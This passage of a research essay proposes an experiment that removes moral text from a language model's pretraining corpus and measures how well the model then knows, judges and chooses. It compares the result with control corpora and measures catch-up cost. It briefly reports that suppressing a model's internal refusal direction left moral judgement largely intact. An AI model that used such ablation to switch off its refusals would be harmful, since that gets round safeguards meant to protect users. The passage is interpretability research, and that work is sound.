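At 100 million words, models still fall short of people even in grammar. Multiplying the word count by a fixed number doesn't correct for this, because the shortfall depends on what is being learned. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. More data improved the models' grammar acceptably, but it improved their grasp of meaning and world knowledge less than it did for models trained on synthetic text.

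The amount also depends on what else a model has learned. In Marosi and Antal's experiments on web text, the data needed to learn a withheld skill, as a share of what a new model needs, was roughly

cost = 24% × 10^(−0.91 s).

Here s measures general progress. It is how far past the target, in natural log odds, a model would be if it predicted equally well elsewhere but had practised the skill all along. The penalty is 24% at s = 0, about 3% at s = 1, and under 0.4% at s = 2. Other kinds of data gave different numbers, but none gave a single quantity to aim for.

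*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) distinguishes two claims about a learner without inborn grammatical rules. The first is that no amount of text could teach it grammar, and the second is that the amount of language a child hears is too little. Successful language models are strong evidence against the first claim but don't refute the second, because they train on far more words than a child hears. The human case supports a similarly limited conclusion about values. Children can acquire human values from tens of millions of words, together with a body, drives and the company of other people, so trillions of words aren't necessary in principle. But this doesn't establish how many words a particular language model needs.

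### A direct test

A direct experiment on models would tell us more about them than any further study of children. Leong and Linzen (2024) show how to run one on a small scale in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*. To find out how a learner discovers that "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is bad English, they removed, altered or added sentences in a 100-million-word corpus, then trained models from the same starting state on the different versions.

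Some evidence suggests that a learner who often encounters a verb in the active voice, but never in the passive, concludes that the passive is wrong. If a filter cuts every apology out of stories but keeps the rest, a model could similarly conclude that apologizing is wrong, so it is safer to remove whole documents.

Suppose a filter flags every document in which praise, blame, thanks or apology plays a substantial part, and that these come to 100 billion tokens. The experimenter also sets aside 100 billion tokens of unrelated text of similar style and difficulty, such as accounts of journeys and repairs, and 100 billion tokens of neutral filler. Three corpora of equal size then look like this, in billions of tokens:

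| Corpus | Shared text | Moral text | Unrelated text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Without moral text | 300 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Control | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The filler should be new text. Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus repeated some text, so only 453.5 billion of its 500 billion tokens were unique. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) sets out the current BabyLM rules, which limit both the number of words in the training set and the total number a model trains on, counting repeats, because a model that trains on a thousand-word article ten times has seen only one article.

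The filter should err on the side of deleting too much. Warstadt estimates that his filter caught 216 of the 218 relevant sentences in a test collection and also removed about 210 harmless ones. Missed sentences matter because even a small amount of relevant text can have a large effect. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models trained with 3% of the relevant examples later needed only a quarter as much training to catch up as models trained with none.

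Researchers should train at least three models on each corpus, each from a different random starting point. That would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and nine such runs would take about 180,000. A pilot with one-billion-parameter models would take about a seventh of that.

To measure knowledge, the researchers could train simple classifiers on the models' internal activity throughout pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), such classifiers could tell apart sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted", after 1,000 pretraining steps. When the moral difference depended on several words together, this took about 5,000 steps. The researchers should use the harder test, because a model whose training data rarely included the word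 "betrayed" could fail the easier one for lack of vocabulary.

To test judgement, researchers could use several rewordings of each story that the boys in Cali read, along with questions about the plot. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. Checking whether a model refuses harmful requests is a poor substitute for either test. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), suppressing the internal direction behind refusal left moral judgement within its normal range in OLMo and Qwen models, though not in Llama.

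Reblitz-Richardson's method is suitable for testing choice because it compares what a model does with what the same model judged to be right. The test should include cases where obeying a written rule hurts someone. When OLMo-3 reasoned before acting in such cases, it moved towards following the rule, and a simple score for good conduct could count that as an improvement.

All the models need the same post-training before this test. One version of that training should teach them only to follow instructions about neutral matters such as arithmetic and recipes, because ordinary assistant data would reintroduce moral text. A second version could use the ordinary data, to see whether any difference between the models remains.

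Finally, the researchers would give the model without moral text the documents it had missed, and count how many it needs:

catch-up cost = moral tokens needed after the gap ÷ moral tokens a new model needs.

If a new model reached 80% on the accident stories after 10 billion tokens of moral text, and the deprived model did so after 0.2 billion, the deprived model would have needed 2% as much text. A low figure could mean that the deprived model had already learned most of morality from other text, or only that a trained model learns anything quickly. To test which explanation is right, the researchers could teach another copy an invented code that shuffles the verdicts among the acts, so that whistling is shameful and breaking a promise is admirable. Marosi and Antal ran a similar control with capitals. Late in training, their model needed 12 times as much text to learn shuffled capitals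 as true ones, but only 1.3 times as much when it started from scratch. With morality, it would be harder to ensure that the shuffled version was as difficult to learn as the real one, so only a large difference would mean much.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model without moral text does as well as the control | The other text carries enough moral information |
| Both do equally badly compared with the complete model | The loss of varied reading matters, not the loss of moral text in particular |
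| The model without moral text does worse but catches up cheaply, and much faster than on the shuffled code | It lacked content and had already learned most of the groundwork |
| It still does worse after as much moral text as a new model needs | Early learning has blocked later learning, so timing matters |
| It is slower than the control on the shuffled code as well | The gap has weakened its ability to learn, as neglect may do in children |
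| It knows and judges as well as the control but chooses worse | Moral text in pretraining affects motivation separately |

If the difference appeared after the neutral post-training but disappeared after ordinary assistant training, pretraining would have set only a starting point that developers can easily change.

The accident stories would also help distinguish between the two predictions about how a model fails. If the model without moral text followed the plot but assigned more blame for innocent accidents than the control did, it would share one specific problem with the institutionalised boys. If it rated even deliberate harm as acceptable, it would be failing in a way that the studies of deprived children have not found.
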